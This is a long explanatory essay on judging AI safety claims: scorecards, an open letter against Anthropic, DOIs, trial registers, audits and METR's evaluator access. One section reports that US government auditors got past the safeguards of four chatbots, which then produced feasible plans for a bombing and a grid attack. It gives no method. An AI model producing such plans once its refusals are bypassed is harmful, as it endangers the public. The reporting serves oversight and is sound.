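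Companies diverged widely after signing the same earlier set of promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, using only what the companies had made public. The average score was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Companies averaged 17% on the promise to protect model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model, and 11 scored zero.

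A score of zero, like a blank on a vendor's FactSheet, may mean only that the company keeps its precautions private. The scores therefore measure whether outsiders can confirm that a company kept its promises, and for many promises they could not. A legislator considering a pledge in place of a law should ask, before the companies sign, what each one will publish that would reveal a breach.

### Scorecards and what they grade

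Scorecards save legislators from reading dozens of policies. Two of the best known both rank AI companies, but they measure different things.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, explicitly grades companies on disclosure. The researchers check each company against 100 indicators, such as whether it describes its training data, and award a point for each one it satisfies. In the 2025 edition, the average score was about 40, with IBM at 95 and xAI at 14. A company can earn a point by publishing an unflattering fact but gets no credit for excellent testing that it keeps private. IBM's score is therefore good evidence that a buyer can find out a lot about its models, but much weaker evidence about how those models behave.

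The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts used public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire to give eight companies letter grades in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, governance and information sharing. The grade for current harms is based partly on outside benchmarks, so the index includes some evidence of how models behave. Grades in most of the other areas depend on the experts' judgment of what companies wrote about themselves.

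That judgement makes it harder for a company to score well with empty paperwork than it would be if the index only counted disclosures. A well-written framework with little substance may still score higher than a sound one that a company keeps private. The grades also depend on the panel's view of what matters, and a reader who thinks the danger of losing control of AI is exaggerated would weight the areas differently.

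Anthropic came first in that edition with a C+. Less than a year later, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and its president, Anthony Aguirre, signed a statement that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Both can be right, because a company can rank first with a poor grade. But a legislator who hears only about the ranking would get a very different impression of Anthropic from one who hears only about the statement.

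### An open letter against a safety brand

Open letters about AI are now common enough that Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compared four recent ones on AI governance. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, signed by Tegmark and Aguirre, appeared eight days later, on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also accuse the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges, which amounts to a charge of safety-washing. The introduction describes Anthropic's rivals as running the same race and singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as a safety company, so a buyer cannot read the statement as a finding that some other company's products are safer.

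Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, set out three more specific charges from the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco non-profit behind the statement:

- Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself but presents it to investors as a core advantage.
- In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for handling dangerous models.
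- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

A reporter can check all three without deciding whether Anthropic is safe. The first requires the share prospectus, the second the old and new versions of the policy, and the third lobbying records and drafts of the bills. These documents are better evidence than the signatures.

The signatures still have some value. *AISN #86* reports that there were more than 1,000 by November 24 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anyone can sign through a form on the website, so the total means little, but a well-known AI researcher who signs risks some reputation. Several AI safety specialists signed, including Geoffrey Irving and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Many other prominent signatories are mathematicians, philosophers and novelists, whose distinction in their own fields does not help them assess a safety policy. Some signatories also lead technology companies, and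 one, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything". Their complaint is harder to dismiss as factional because people who want AI development to stop and people who want it to speed up both endorse it. But some may have signed because they fear the technology, and others because they fear that one company will control it. A thousand signatures on one statement therefore shouldn't be counted as independent findings that Anthropic's models are dangerous.

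In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety wrote that it had "joined" a coalition in signing the statement. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in their newsletter that the organisation had led it. The contact addresses on the statement's website are also the organisation's, so a reporter could have worked out on the first day who was behind it.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the charges one by one. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a company spokesperson defended it in general terms, saying that Anthropic has tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. The underlying disagreement is about strategy. Building powerful AI could reduce the risk if a careful company at the front of the field pulls its rivals towards better practice, but it increases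 the risk if that company's presence mainly makes everyone go faster. Neither the signatures nor the spokesperson's reply provides evidence on which is true.

### Experts who testify

Legislators can question an expert witness, but not a letter or a scorecard. Testimony is most useful when the witness reports something others can check, such as a test the witness ran or a decision the witness saw a company make. It is less useful when the witness relays the general sentiment in their profession.

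Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers Adler knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". A legislator who heard this at a hearing would want to know how many researchers think this, how Adler knows them and what they have seen. Adler also co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, and so has relevant knowledge but also an interest in persuading people that companies need outside standards. A witness from an AI company has the opposite interest and often better access to the facts.

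Employees have the most direct knowledge and risk the most by speaking. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns and later spoke at a protest outside its headquarters. Giving up a job there is good evidence that Coxon's concern is sincere. Sincere people can still be wrong, though, and colleagues who stayed may have seen the same things and judged them differently. Committees also choose their witnesses, so agreement among most of a panel may reflect who was invited more than the state of the field.

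### A test that Congress's own watchdog ran

Legislators who can order an independent test do not have to choose between a company's account and its critics'. A test is independent if the seller does not control the people who design, pay for or publish it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran one in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes how staff covertly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help someone plan an attack.

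Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that GAO chose two scenarios after talking to experts: a bombing intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. GAO used usage statistics to pick the four most popular platforms as of April 2026, then randomly assigned each one to a scenario. Its public summary labels the results Platform A to Platform D without identifying which product is which.

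All four platforms produced a plan in less than 12 hours. Each platform's safeguards reacted, for instance by refusing or suspending an account, but GAO got past them every time. GAO then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were feasible. The information was not new, but GAO concluded that the platforms had assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. Company officials generally responded that they would keep improving safety.

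The design avoids several weaknesses of the other signals. GAO tested the products' output, so a company with weak safeguards could not have passed by writing a better policy. The companies did not know about the test, so they could not prepare for it. GAO chose the products by popularity, which left it little room to pick an easy target, and it checked whether alarming answers would work.

The result is more useful to a legislator than to a buyer. If these safeguards reliably stopped a determined user, four failures out of four would be very unlikely, so the exercise is strong evidence that they don't. A buyer choosing among the four products learns almost nothing, because all of them failed and the summary does not show which did worse. GAO also did not measure how often the safeguards stop an ordinary person who gives up after the first refusal, and it cautions that the time needed to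 get past them could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

The exercise was also slow. GAO tested the platforms in the spring, completed its report in October and released it publicly on November 18, and developers can replace a model in less time than that. Members of Congress who want to know whether the companies have improved safety as they promised will need GAO to repeat the test unannounced.

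## What does a DOI, a patent filing or an entry in an official register prove?

GAO's test is credible because government staff designed and ran it. Much of what a small vendor can show a buyer looks official only because a recognised body holds a record of it, such as a document with a DOI, a patent application or a page on a government website. The record's value as evidence depends on what the body checked before accepting it, which is usually very little.

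### How a DOI is issued

A DOI, or Digital Object Identifier, is a permanent link to a registered document or dataset. For example, 10.1201/9781003455332 leads to a book called *Yak Milk*. Crossref's *How do I spot a fake "DOI"?* (2025) explains that 12 registration agencies around the world issue DOIs under rules they share through the DOI Foundation. Crossref is the largest of them. The process has four steps:

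1. A publisher or other organisation joins an agency and gets a prefix, such as 10.1201.
2. The organisation adds a suffix of its own for each item it wants to register.
3. It sends the agency the item's metadata, including the title, the authors, the date and the web address where readers can find it.
4. Once the agency has registered the DOI, the doi.org website sends anyone who enters it to that address. If the item moves, the organisation updates the address and the DOI stays the same.

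Crossref mostly checks the applicant. It looks at which journals or books the applicant plans to register, whether another member has already registered them, and whether each item will have a suitable web page. It does not review the research. Some DOI agencies register music, films or construction materials, for which peer review would make no sense.

Authors don't need to join an agency, because a repository can register a DOI for them. Zenodo, an open research repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, does this by default for every upload. Its policy page *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?* states that it "does not assess the scientific correctness or quality of submissions" and leaves that to peer reviewers and expert communities. So anyone with an account can get a DOI for a document that nobody else has read.

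A vendor can get a DOI as easily without a working product as with one, so a DOI is almost no evidence that the product works. It does let a buyer cite the document and find it again after the vendor redesigns its website.

### Why people take a DOI for peer review

A DOI does not prove that a work has been peer reviewed. The more than 165 million records registered with Crossref include 8.8 million components, such as individual figures and tables, and more than 160,000 research grants. Some researchers, such as Alalaq (2025), still believe that a DOI is evidence of quality. In *The Importance of the Digital Object Identifier (DOI)*, Alalaq wrote that DOIs are associated with peer-reviewed research and help to distinguish reputable journals from predatory ones, which typically charge authors while misrepresenting their peer review. The paper's evidence is mostly about volume, such as the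 number of Crossref records.

Alalaq also reports that articles with a DOI average 16 citations, compared with 5 for those without. That gap could arise even if DOIs had no effect, because established journals attract more citations and may also be more likely to register DOIs.

Unreviewed documents on Zenodo have DOIs, so a DOI doesn't show that a document is good. Readers can easily come to associate DOIs with good papers because most papers in well-known journals have them.

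### How people misuse DOIs

Some apparent DOIs are fake. Crossref sometimes finds that a publisher applying for membership displays strings that no agency registered. Some are easy to spot, such as one that begins with 7, since every real DOI begins with "10." and a number. Others look almost identical to real DOIs, and their issuers run websites with addresses very close to doi.org. Crossref assumes the publishers were deceived, but makes them remove the strings before it will consider their applications.

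A buyer can check a DOI in a few seconds by pasting it into a browser after "https://doi.org/". Clicking a DOI on a web page is less reliable, because the page can display a false DOI and link it directly to the document. An error message doesn't prove deception, since some publishing software assigns DOIs automatically and the publisher may never have registered them.

A real DOI can carry false metadata. *Sneaked references* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2023) starts with a journal article that had 107 citations but only 62 downloads less than two months after publication. Most of the papers that supposedly cited it came from three journals and did not mention it. Those citations existed only in the metadata registered with Crossref, which publishes its members' metadata without correcting it. Other services collected this metadata and counted the citations.

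The researchers compared the number of references in each of 3,506 articles in the three journals, all from one publisher, with the number registered at Crossref. One article listed seven references but had 47 in its Crossref metadata. Across the three journals, at least 5,978 of the 65,836 registered references, or 9%, did not appear in the articles. The true number may be higher because the method compares only totals and misses cases where a false reference replaced a real one.

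Carelessness explains some of the excess. In one case, the publisher had registered the same list of 27 references four times. But two scholars gained 3,103 and 1,564 extra citations, which is hard to explain as a clerical error. The figures do not show who added the references or whether either scholar knew about them. They also do not show how common the practice is, because the researchers chose journals where they had already noticed something wrong. A buyer who sees that a vendor's paper has 100 citations should still open a few of the citing papers.

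A DOI also does not prove that the named author wrote the document. In *False authorship*, Spinellis (2025) describes an article called "Global Business Strategies in the Digital Age" that had a valid DOI and carried Spinellis's name and university, although Spinellis had neither written nor submitted it. A language model appears to have written the text. The journal, which seems to be predatory, later removed the article from its website, but the DOI was still registered when Spinellis wrote the paper.

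Spinellis then examined the 53 of the journal's 220 articles with the fewest in-text citations and judged at least 48 to be mostly AI-generated. These were the most suspicious articles, so the proportion does not apply to the whole journal. Two of the supposed authors had died years before their articles appeared. Conference proceedings from Springer Nature, a major academic publisher, have since cited at least one of the AI-generated articles. Spinellis also got ChatGPT to write a 1,900-word article from 67 words of instructions.

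### Stem-cell clinics on ClinicalTrials.gov

People can mistake a listing in the US government's register of clinical trials for an approval. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US agency for medical research, opened the register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000 so that patients, doctors and researchers could see which experimental treatments were being tested. The people running a study write its entry and attest that the study follows the applicable rules. Rebecca Williams, the site's assistant director, told KFF Health News (*Warning*) that it relies heavily on the honor system.

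The article describes Linda Smith, a retired hospital administrator with damaged knees, who found a stem-cell study on the site. When she called StemGenex, the clinic running it, a screener told her that taking part would cost $14,000. The listing had not mentioned a charge. StemGenex advertised on its website that its studies were registered through NIH, which it said gave it a "significant advantage" over clinics with unregistered studies. StemGenex replied that it charged for the treatment and not for the study, which only observed patients before and after. But patients could not join the study without buying the treatment.

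Leigh Turner, a bioethicist then at the University of Minnesota, searched the register for more cases. In *ClinicalTrials.gov, stem cells and 'pay-to-participate' clinical studies* (2017), he concluded that many US businesses were using the register to recruit customers for stem-cell treatments that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved. According to *Pay-to-participate stem cell clinical trials*, a blog post from California's stem-cell funding agency, CIRM, seven listings disclosed that patients paid, using terms such as "patient-funded". Another 11 did not, and Turner identified the charges from other public information.

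The eighteen were a tiny share of the roughly 250,000 studies then on the register, but a patient searching for a stem-cell treatment for an incurable disease was much more likely to find one than someone picking a listing at random. Similarly, most documents in a repository may be honest research, but a buyer of AI safety products sees the ones that vendors choose to put in their brochures.

The studies were also unlikely to show whether the treatments worked. Science-Based Medicine, a blog openly hostile to for-profit stem-cell clinics, found that almost none of the studies assigned patients to treatments at random or kept patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. Without a comparison group, a clinic cannot tell whether its cells helped or the patient would have improved anyway.

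*Responsible Translation of Stem Cell Research* describes three women with a retinal disease who went legally blind after taking part in what they believed was a registered trial. They had paid $5,000 for a procedure that no clinical trial had studied, and the clinic treated both eyes at the same time. At least one of the women reportedly contacted the clinic after learning about a study it had listed on the register.

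### What changed after the warnings

NIH responded mainly with disclaimers. In March 2017, a few months before Turner's paper, it put a notice on the homepage saying that a listing was not an endorsement, according to an NIH statement quoted by Government Technology. By October, the notice was on every study's page so that people arriving from a search engine would also see it, according to IRB Advisor's *NIH Considers Action on Pay-to-Participate Trials* (2017). NIH also confirmed that studies could charge patients and stay on the register, and said it was considering further steps.

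Turner thought the disclaimer was inadequate and wanted NIH to screen studies before listing them. In particular, Turner wanted NIH to check that the FDA had allowed any study that needed its permission. Turner acknowledged that screening would take more money at a time when politicians were talking about cutting the agency's budget.

NIH's position has some merit. No general rule forbids charging people to take part in research, and King (2021) writes in *Paying to participate?* that whether it is acceptable "depends". NIH argued that listing every study that follows the law makes research more transparent. An open register also lets critics find dubious studies, as Turner did. But a disclaimer leaves the checking to patients, who are often ill and rarely able to judge a study's design.

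Two years later the listings were still useful to clinics. An investigation by the medical news site STAT, quoted in Science-Based Medicine, found that the register still listed studies from several businesses that the FDA had taken action against. One was still marked "Recruiting" even though the FDA had warned that the company's products were unapproved and raised safety concerns. The head of another clinic told STAT that the listings brought in few patients but helped its credibility, because an "educated consumer" might look the study up. Even a careful consumer who did so would be reading what the clinic itself wrote.

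ISSCR, the international society for stem-cell researchers, asked the FDA to use its power to fine people who submit false information to the register, starting with these clinics. NIH redesigned the site in June 2023. The National Library of Medicine, the part of NIH that runs the site, now warns in a fact sheet that a listing does not mean the federal government has evaluated the study.

Turner (2026), in *Digital Archiving of Direct-to-Consumer Marketing Claims*, writes that businesses still promote studies that patients pay to join and that some of these studies are "little more than marketing devices". In the patient survey *Clinical use of autologous cell-based therapies in an evolving regulatory landscape*, 41 respondents said they had paid to receive a cell therapy in a clinical trial, though the figure does not show how many of those trials were on the register. In November 2026,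 Foong (2026), in *At last*, reported that the FDA had won a permanent injunction against a group of stem-cell clinics in California. An injunction, unlike a disclaimer, can stop a clinic from selling a treatment, but this one took years and covers only one group.

### Most clinics do without official signals

Surveys of clinics' websites suggest, however, that most dubious sellers do not depend on official-looking records. *Online marketing practices of regenerative medicine clinics in US-Mexico border region* (Chavez, Shah and colleagues, 2021) reports that, of 110 websites found advertising stem-cell and similar treatments in Tijuana, Mexico, 99.1% did not mention an academic affiliation "or other overt tokens of scientific legitimacy".

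That summary is too broad, because the 99.1% refers only to academic affiliations. In the study's detailed results, 20.9% of the websites claimed accreditation from a professional organisation and 12.7% claimed approval from Mexico's health regulator. Only 5.5% mentioned conducting clinical trials. One website claimed an approved patent, and none claimed a pending one.

*Weighing up the evidence used by direct-to-consumer stem cell businesses* (Cook, Richey and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern on the websites of 59 businesses in the southwestern United States. Only four mentioned registered trials, while 42 carried patient testimonials and 58 had textbook-style descriptions of stem cells. A buyer who learns to distrust DOIs and register entries will therefore still face most weak claims, which rely on satisfied customers and technical language.

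Citations to real research can also mislead buyers. Of the 59 businesses, 21 cited a total of 261 peer-reviewed papers, fewer than 1% of them from potentially predatory journals. Yet only six papers, about 2%, directly supported the treatment the business sold. Many of the others reported studies that used different cells or animals, or had no control group. An AI vendor can likewise cite a sound paper about a method that its product uses only in part or has never been tested with. A buyer who confirms that the DOI works still has to check whether the researchers tested the product on sale.

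A register is useful for exposing false claims of registration. In Tijuana, 13 websites claimed a licence to practise regenerative medicine, but Chavez and colleagues could match only one of them to the available licensing records. A buyer can look up a licence, a patent number or a DOI in minutes, and one who finds nothing has good reason to ask the vendor for an explanation.

### What an AI safety vendor can file

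Suppose a company with two employees sells a filter for school chatbots. Its website mentions a pending patent, an "alignment framework" with a DOI, a response to a government consultation, hosted on an official site, and alignment with guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. All of this may be true, and the founders may have good reasons for each filing.

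In the framework, the founders explain how AI systems should behave and how to keep them behaving that way. The DOI shows that somebody registered the document, and lets a school district find it again. The DOI does not show that an expert has read the framework, that the filter follows it, or that a filter following it would protect pupils.

"Patent pending" may mean only that the company has filed a provisional application. In the United States, this reserves a filing date, usually for a few hundred dollars or less in official fees. The patent office does not examine whether the invention is new or works, and the application expires after 12 months unless the company follows it with a full one. The office does not normally publish provisional applications, so a buyer cannot read one unless the company provides a copy. A young company may file one just to protect an idea while it looks for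 money or customers.

If the company files a full application, an examiner assesses whether the invention is new, not obvious and described well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. A granted patent is therefore some evidence of originality. But the examiner does not measure how many dangerous replies the filter stops, and a new kind of filter can work worse than an old one. A patent also costs about as much for an ineffective filter as for an effective one, so by Spence's reasoning it does little to distinguish them.

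The consultation response shows that the company sent its views to a government body, which published them. Government bodies often publish responses from companies, campaigners and private citizens without endorsing them. Critics of ClinicalTrials.gov told KFF Health News that patients took its ".gov" address as a stamp of approval, and a school official could easily make the same mistake about a consultation response on a government website. Even if the government adopted one of the company's suggestions, that would be evidence about the suggestion, not the filter.

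NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary guidance on how organisations can govern, map, measure and manage the risks of AI. NIST does not certify products against it, so "aligned with NIST" is the company's own judgement unless an outside auditor has assessed it. The company may have spent months applying the framework carefully, or only an afternoon matching headings. The district can find out by asking for the company's measurements, including what it tested, how often the filter failed and what it changed afterwards.

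The same two people wrote the framework, the application, the response and the claim of alignment, although together the four items look like recognition from four separate institutions. Nobody else tested the filter. The district has learned that the founders are organised and take part in public debate, which is mildly encouraging, but it has learned almost nothing about what will happen when a pupil uses the chatbot.

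### Repositories tighten their rules

Language models have made it easy to produce documents that look like research, and repositories have responded by restricting what they accept. In late 2025 arXiv, where many AI researchers post papers before peer review, stopped accepting most computer science review articles and position papers unless they had already passed peer review elsewhere. Since January 2026, an institutional email address alone has not been enough for a new author to post. The author needs both that address and earlier papers on arXiv, or else an endorsement from an established author. These rules keep out some self-published frameworks, but an endorser only vouches that a person is suitable to post and does not review the paper.

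Zenodo's rules now exclude AI-generated work with no verifiable basis in research by humans. They also exclude manifestos and opinion pieces with no research component, descriptions of commercial services and anything uploaded mainly for promotion. The companion policy, *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?*, allows authors to use AI for editing, translation, coding and data analysis if they take responsibility for the results. Authors should disclose substantial use, but Zenodo will not remove a work solely because they failed to do so. Warning signs include invented references, internal contradictions and speculation presented as established findings.

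Zenodo treats disputed research more cautiously, because removing it too readily could limit academic freedom. It may remove such work or label it with links to peer reviews. It is sensible to distinguish work with no research behind it from research that may be wrong, but this can be hard with a theoretical framework by an independent author, who may have no data or laboratory records to show.

In 2026 Zenodo removed about 870 works from a single account, and the account holder objected. The case shows that one account can accumulate hundreds of records, so the number of DOIs behind a framework is no better a guide to its quality than a single DOI. Neither the objection nor the removal by Zenodo, which does not judge correctness, proves whether the works were sound.

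The new rules may make a work's presence on either site slightly more informative. The gain is limited on Zenodo, which by default registers a DOI when an upload is published, possibly before anyone has checked the work against the rules. Works posted before the rules changed may also still be online.

The table sets out what each kind of record can establish for a buyer.

| Register or filing | What it verifies | What it leaves unverified |
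|---|---|---|
| DOI | An organisation registered the item and supplied its metadata. | Whether the metadata is accurate, the named authors wrote the item or anyone reviewed it |
| Zenodo record | Someone uploaded the work, and Zenodo has not removed it. | Whether the work is correct, and often whether it meets Zenodo's own rules |
| arXiv paper | The author met the conditions for posting, and the paper passed basic moderation. | Whether the findings are right or apply to a product on sale |
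| Provisional US patent application | The applicant filed a description of an invention on a certain date. | Whether the invention is new, works or makes anything safer |
| Granted US patent | An examiner found the invention new, not obvious and adequately described. | How well the product works, and whether it is safe |
| ClinicalTrials.gov entry | The sponsor described a study and attested that it follows the rules. | Whether the treatment works, the study is well designed or patients must pay |
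| Consultation response on an official site | Someone submitted the response, and the government body published it. | Whether the government agrees with it or has looked at the product |
| Claim of alignment with NIST guidance | Nothing, unless someone outside the company has assessed it. | Whether the company followed the guidance, and whether the product is safer as a result |

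## Can certificates, audits and outside evaluators be trusted?

A certificate can be much more useful than a DOI because an outside auditor examines evidence that a DOI registry never requests. Its usefulness depends on what the auditor examined and whom the auditor needs to please. Most audit arrangements differ in who chooses the auditor, who pays, who sees the raw results, and who may publish them.

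### What four certificates cover

A SOC 2 audit, designed by the American accountants' institute AICPA, produces a report instead of a simple pass. The company describes its system and its controls, such as limits on which staff can open customer files. An accounting firm then tests the controls and gives an opinion. The audit always covers security, and the company decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or "processing integrity" (whether processing is complete and accurate). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months.

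ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company assesses its own risks, selects controls, and explains why it left out any control the standard lists. If a certification body is satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for three years and returns for yearly checks. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same method to AI. The company needs an AI policy, people responsible for it, assessments of how its AI systems could affect people, and a routine for monitoring and correcting those systems.

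All three mainly concern how a company manages itself. Suppose a company that sells a filter to schools finds that it misses 30% of replies about self-harm. The company records the risk, has a senior manager accept it, and schedules a review in six months. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could approve that process, because the standard sets no maximum miss rate. The certificate would still be some evidence that the company measures its failures and holds someone responsible for them.

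AIUC-1 comes closer to what a school district wants to know. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also offers insurance, launched it in 2025 for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. Testers review controls and also attack the agent itself, for instance by trying to make it leak data or produce harmful output, and they repeat the tests every quarter. The company has a reason to be strict, since an insurer loses money when an agent it covers fails, but its need for customers could make it lenient. The scheme is also too new to have much of a record.

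| Scheme | What the examiner looks at | Does the examiner test how the AI behaves? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls over security, plus any other areas the company adds | Generally not |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The system for managing information security | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The system for managing AI risks | Not directly. The auditor checks that the company has a process for testing. |
| AIUC-1 | Controls, and the agent's responses to attacks | Yes, for the agent and the risks in scope |

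The first two matter to a district worried about strangers reading pupils' conversations, but they have little bearing on what the chatbot will write to a pupil.

### The Delve affair

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates quickly. In December 2025 a few hundred of its clients received an email claiming that Delve had exposed their audit reports through a publicly accessible spreadsheet and that the reports were fraudulent. An anonymous employee of one client, writing as deepdelver, then investigated with people from other clients and detailed the accusations in *Delve* (2026).

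The central allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' test procedures and conclusions before any auditor reviewed a client's evidence, and that audit firms then signed the results. Accounts of the leak put the number of nearly identical SOC 2 reports at 493 or 494. If the allegation is true, this was a serious breach of the profession's rules, which bar whoever puts the controls in place from also vouching for them.

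Auditors reuse standard language for standard controls, so similar wording alone proves little. Identical results would be much harder to explain, because companies differ in their staff, software and mistakes.

deepdelver also describes the process from the client's side. The platform supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, along with ten default risks for the risk assessment. The client could publish a page listing its security measures before it had done any work, and the page mentioned a penetration test, a simulated attack, that nobody had carried out. deepdelver admits that the client adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because it lacked the time to rewrite them. People rarely invent details that embarrass their own employer, which makes this part more believable.

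According to deepdelver, an anonymous accuser who was an unhappy Delve customer, Delve denied everything when clients asked and blamed jealous competitors. deepdelver posted links to the leaked files, so others can compare the wording, but the files alone do not show who wrote each conclusion or when. As of early December 2026, no court, regulator or professional body appears to have published a finding, so the accusations of fraud against Delve and the audit firms remain allegations.

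The price negotiation is informative even if the worst accusations are false. deepdelver reports that Delve first asked for $15,000, then dropped to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included, after the client threatened to go to a competitor. A company that needs a report to close a sale gains nothing by paying extra for an auditor who might find a problem. The people who later rely on the report would gladly pay for a stricter audit, but they have no part in the deal.

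### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

Benjamin Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, studied what happens to a certificate when the certifier checks too little. TRUSTe, the privacy certifier mentioned earlier, let approved websites display its seal. Edelman compared sites with and without the seal from a large list of popular websites, using ratings from a company called SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software visited sites, downloaded their programs and gave them email addresses to see whether spyware or spam followed.

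SiteAdvisor rated 2.5% of the uncertified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 5.4% of the certified ones. The odds that a site was trustworthy were therefore 39 to 1 without the seal and about 17.5 to 1 with it. Because few sites held the seal, the odds for uncertified sites approximate those for the whole market, which gives the seal a likelihood ratio of about 17.5/39, or 0.45. A visitor should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal, although most certified sites were trustworthy.

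Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. An obscure, untrustworthy site has more to gain from a seal than a famous shop does, so it is more likely to apply if the certifier rejects almost nobody. The pattern also held among complex commercial sites alone, so it did not arise merely because commercial sites are both riskier and more likely to want seals. A rival privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation with a stricter review, did not show the same problem.

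The comparison has limits. TRUSTe assessed privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware, so a site could fail one test and deserve to pass the other. Edelman had also advised SiteAdvisor. Because the study compares sites at a single point in time, it cannot show that the seal made any site behave worse.

The mechanism plausibly applies to AI safety products, where an unknown vendor gains more from a badge than a famous developer does. The figures can't be carried over, because nobody has compared the behaviour of certified and uncertified AI products on a similar scale. A buyer checking a scheme for this problem could start by asking how many applicants it has rejected.

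### Who picks the pollution auditor

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) measured the effect of changing auditors' incentives. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom they chose and paid themselves.

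The researchers ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, covering 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made several changes together:

- they assigned an auditor to each factory at random;
- they paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool;
- they sent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements;
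- in the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Factories under the new system also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters accounted for much of the fall.

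Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which makes it hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest firms. But the researchers introduced the main changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. For example, paying auditors from a pool might achieve little if nobody repeats their measurements.

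The result is the best available evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an examiner. In a SOC 2 audit, too, the company being audited does both. But an AI model's behaviour is harder to measure than factory pollution. Particulates have a standard unit and a legal limit, and a second inspector can test the same chimney. A model's behaviour depends on the prompt, the settings and the version, and for many risks nobody has agreed on a limit. Gujarat's regulator could also punish factories that broke the rules, so an honest reading could lead to a penalty.

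The lesson applies most directly to narrow claims. A group of school districts could pick a laboratory at random to test each filter on hidden conversations, pay for the tests from a common fund, and have a second laboratory repeat one test in ten. A developer's claim that it will keep control of its most powerful models would be much harder to test this way, partly because few organisations have the skill to examine it.

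### METR inside Anthropic

METR, a non-profit evaluator, studies whether developers of the most advanced AI are on track to lose control of their systems. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the inspectors regulators station inside large banks.

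Anthropic cannot veto METR's assessments but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. Examples include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may publicly criticise a redaction only if it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

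Donors fund METR, which reports that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones, although it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of companies' models. By this account, METR is much more financially independent of the companies it evaluates than an ordinary certifier is. But free use and access are still valuable, and an evaluator that offended a developer could lose both.

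METR has nonetheless published unwelcome findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model, and METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

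The August edition also shows why access matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but someone who read only that statement would not have known how close the estimate was to two.

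#### What the public could not see

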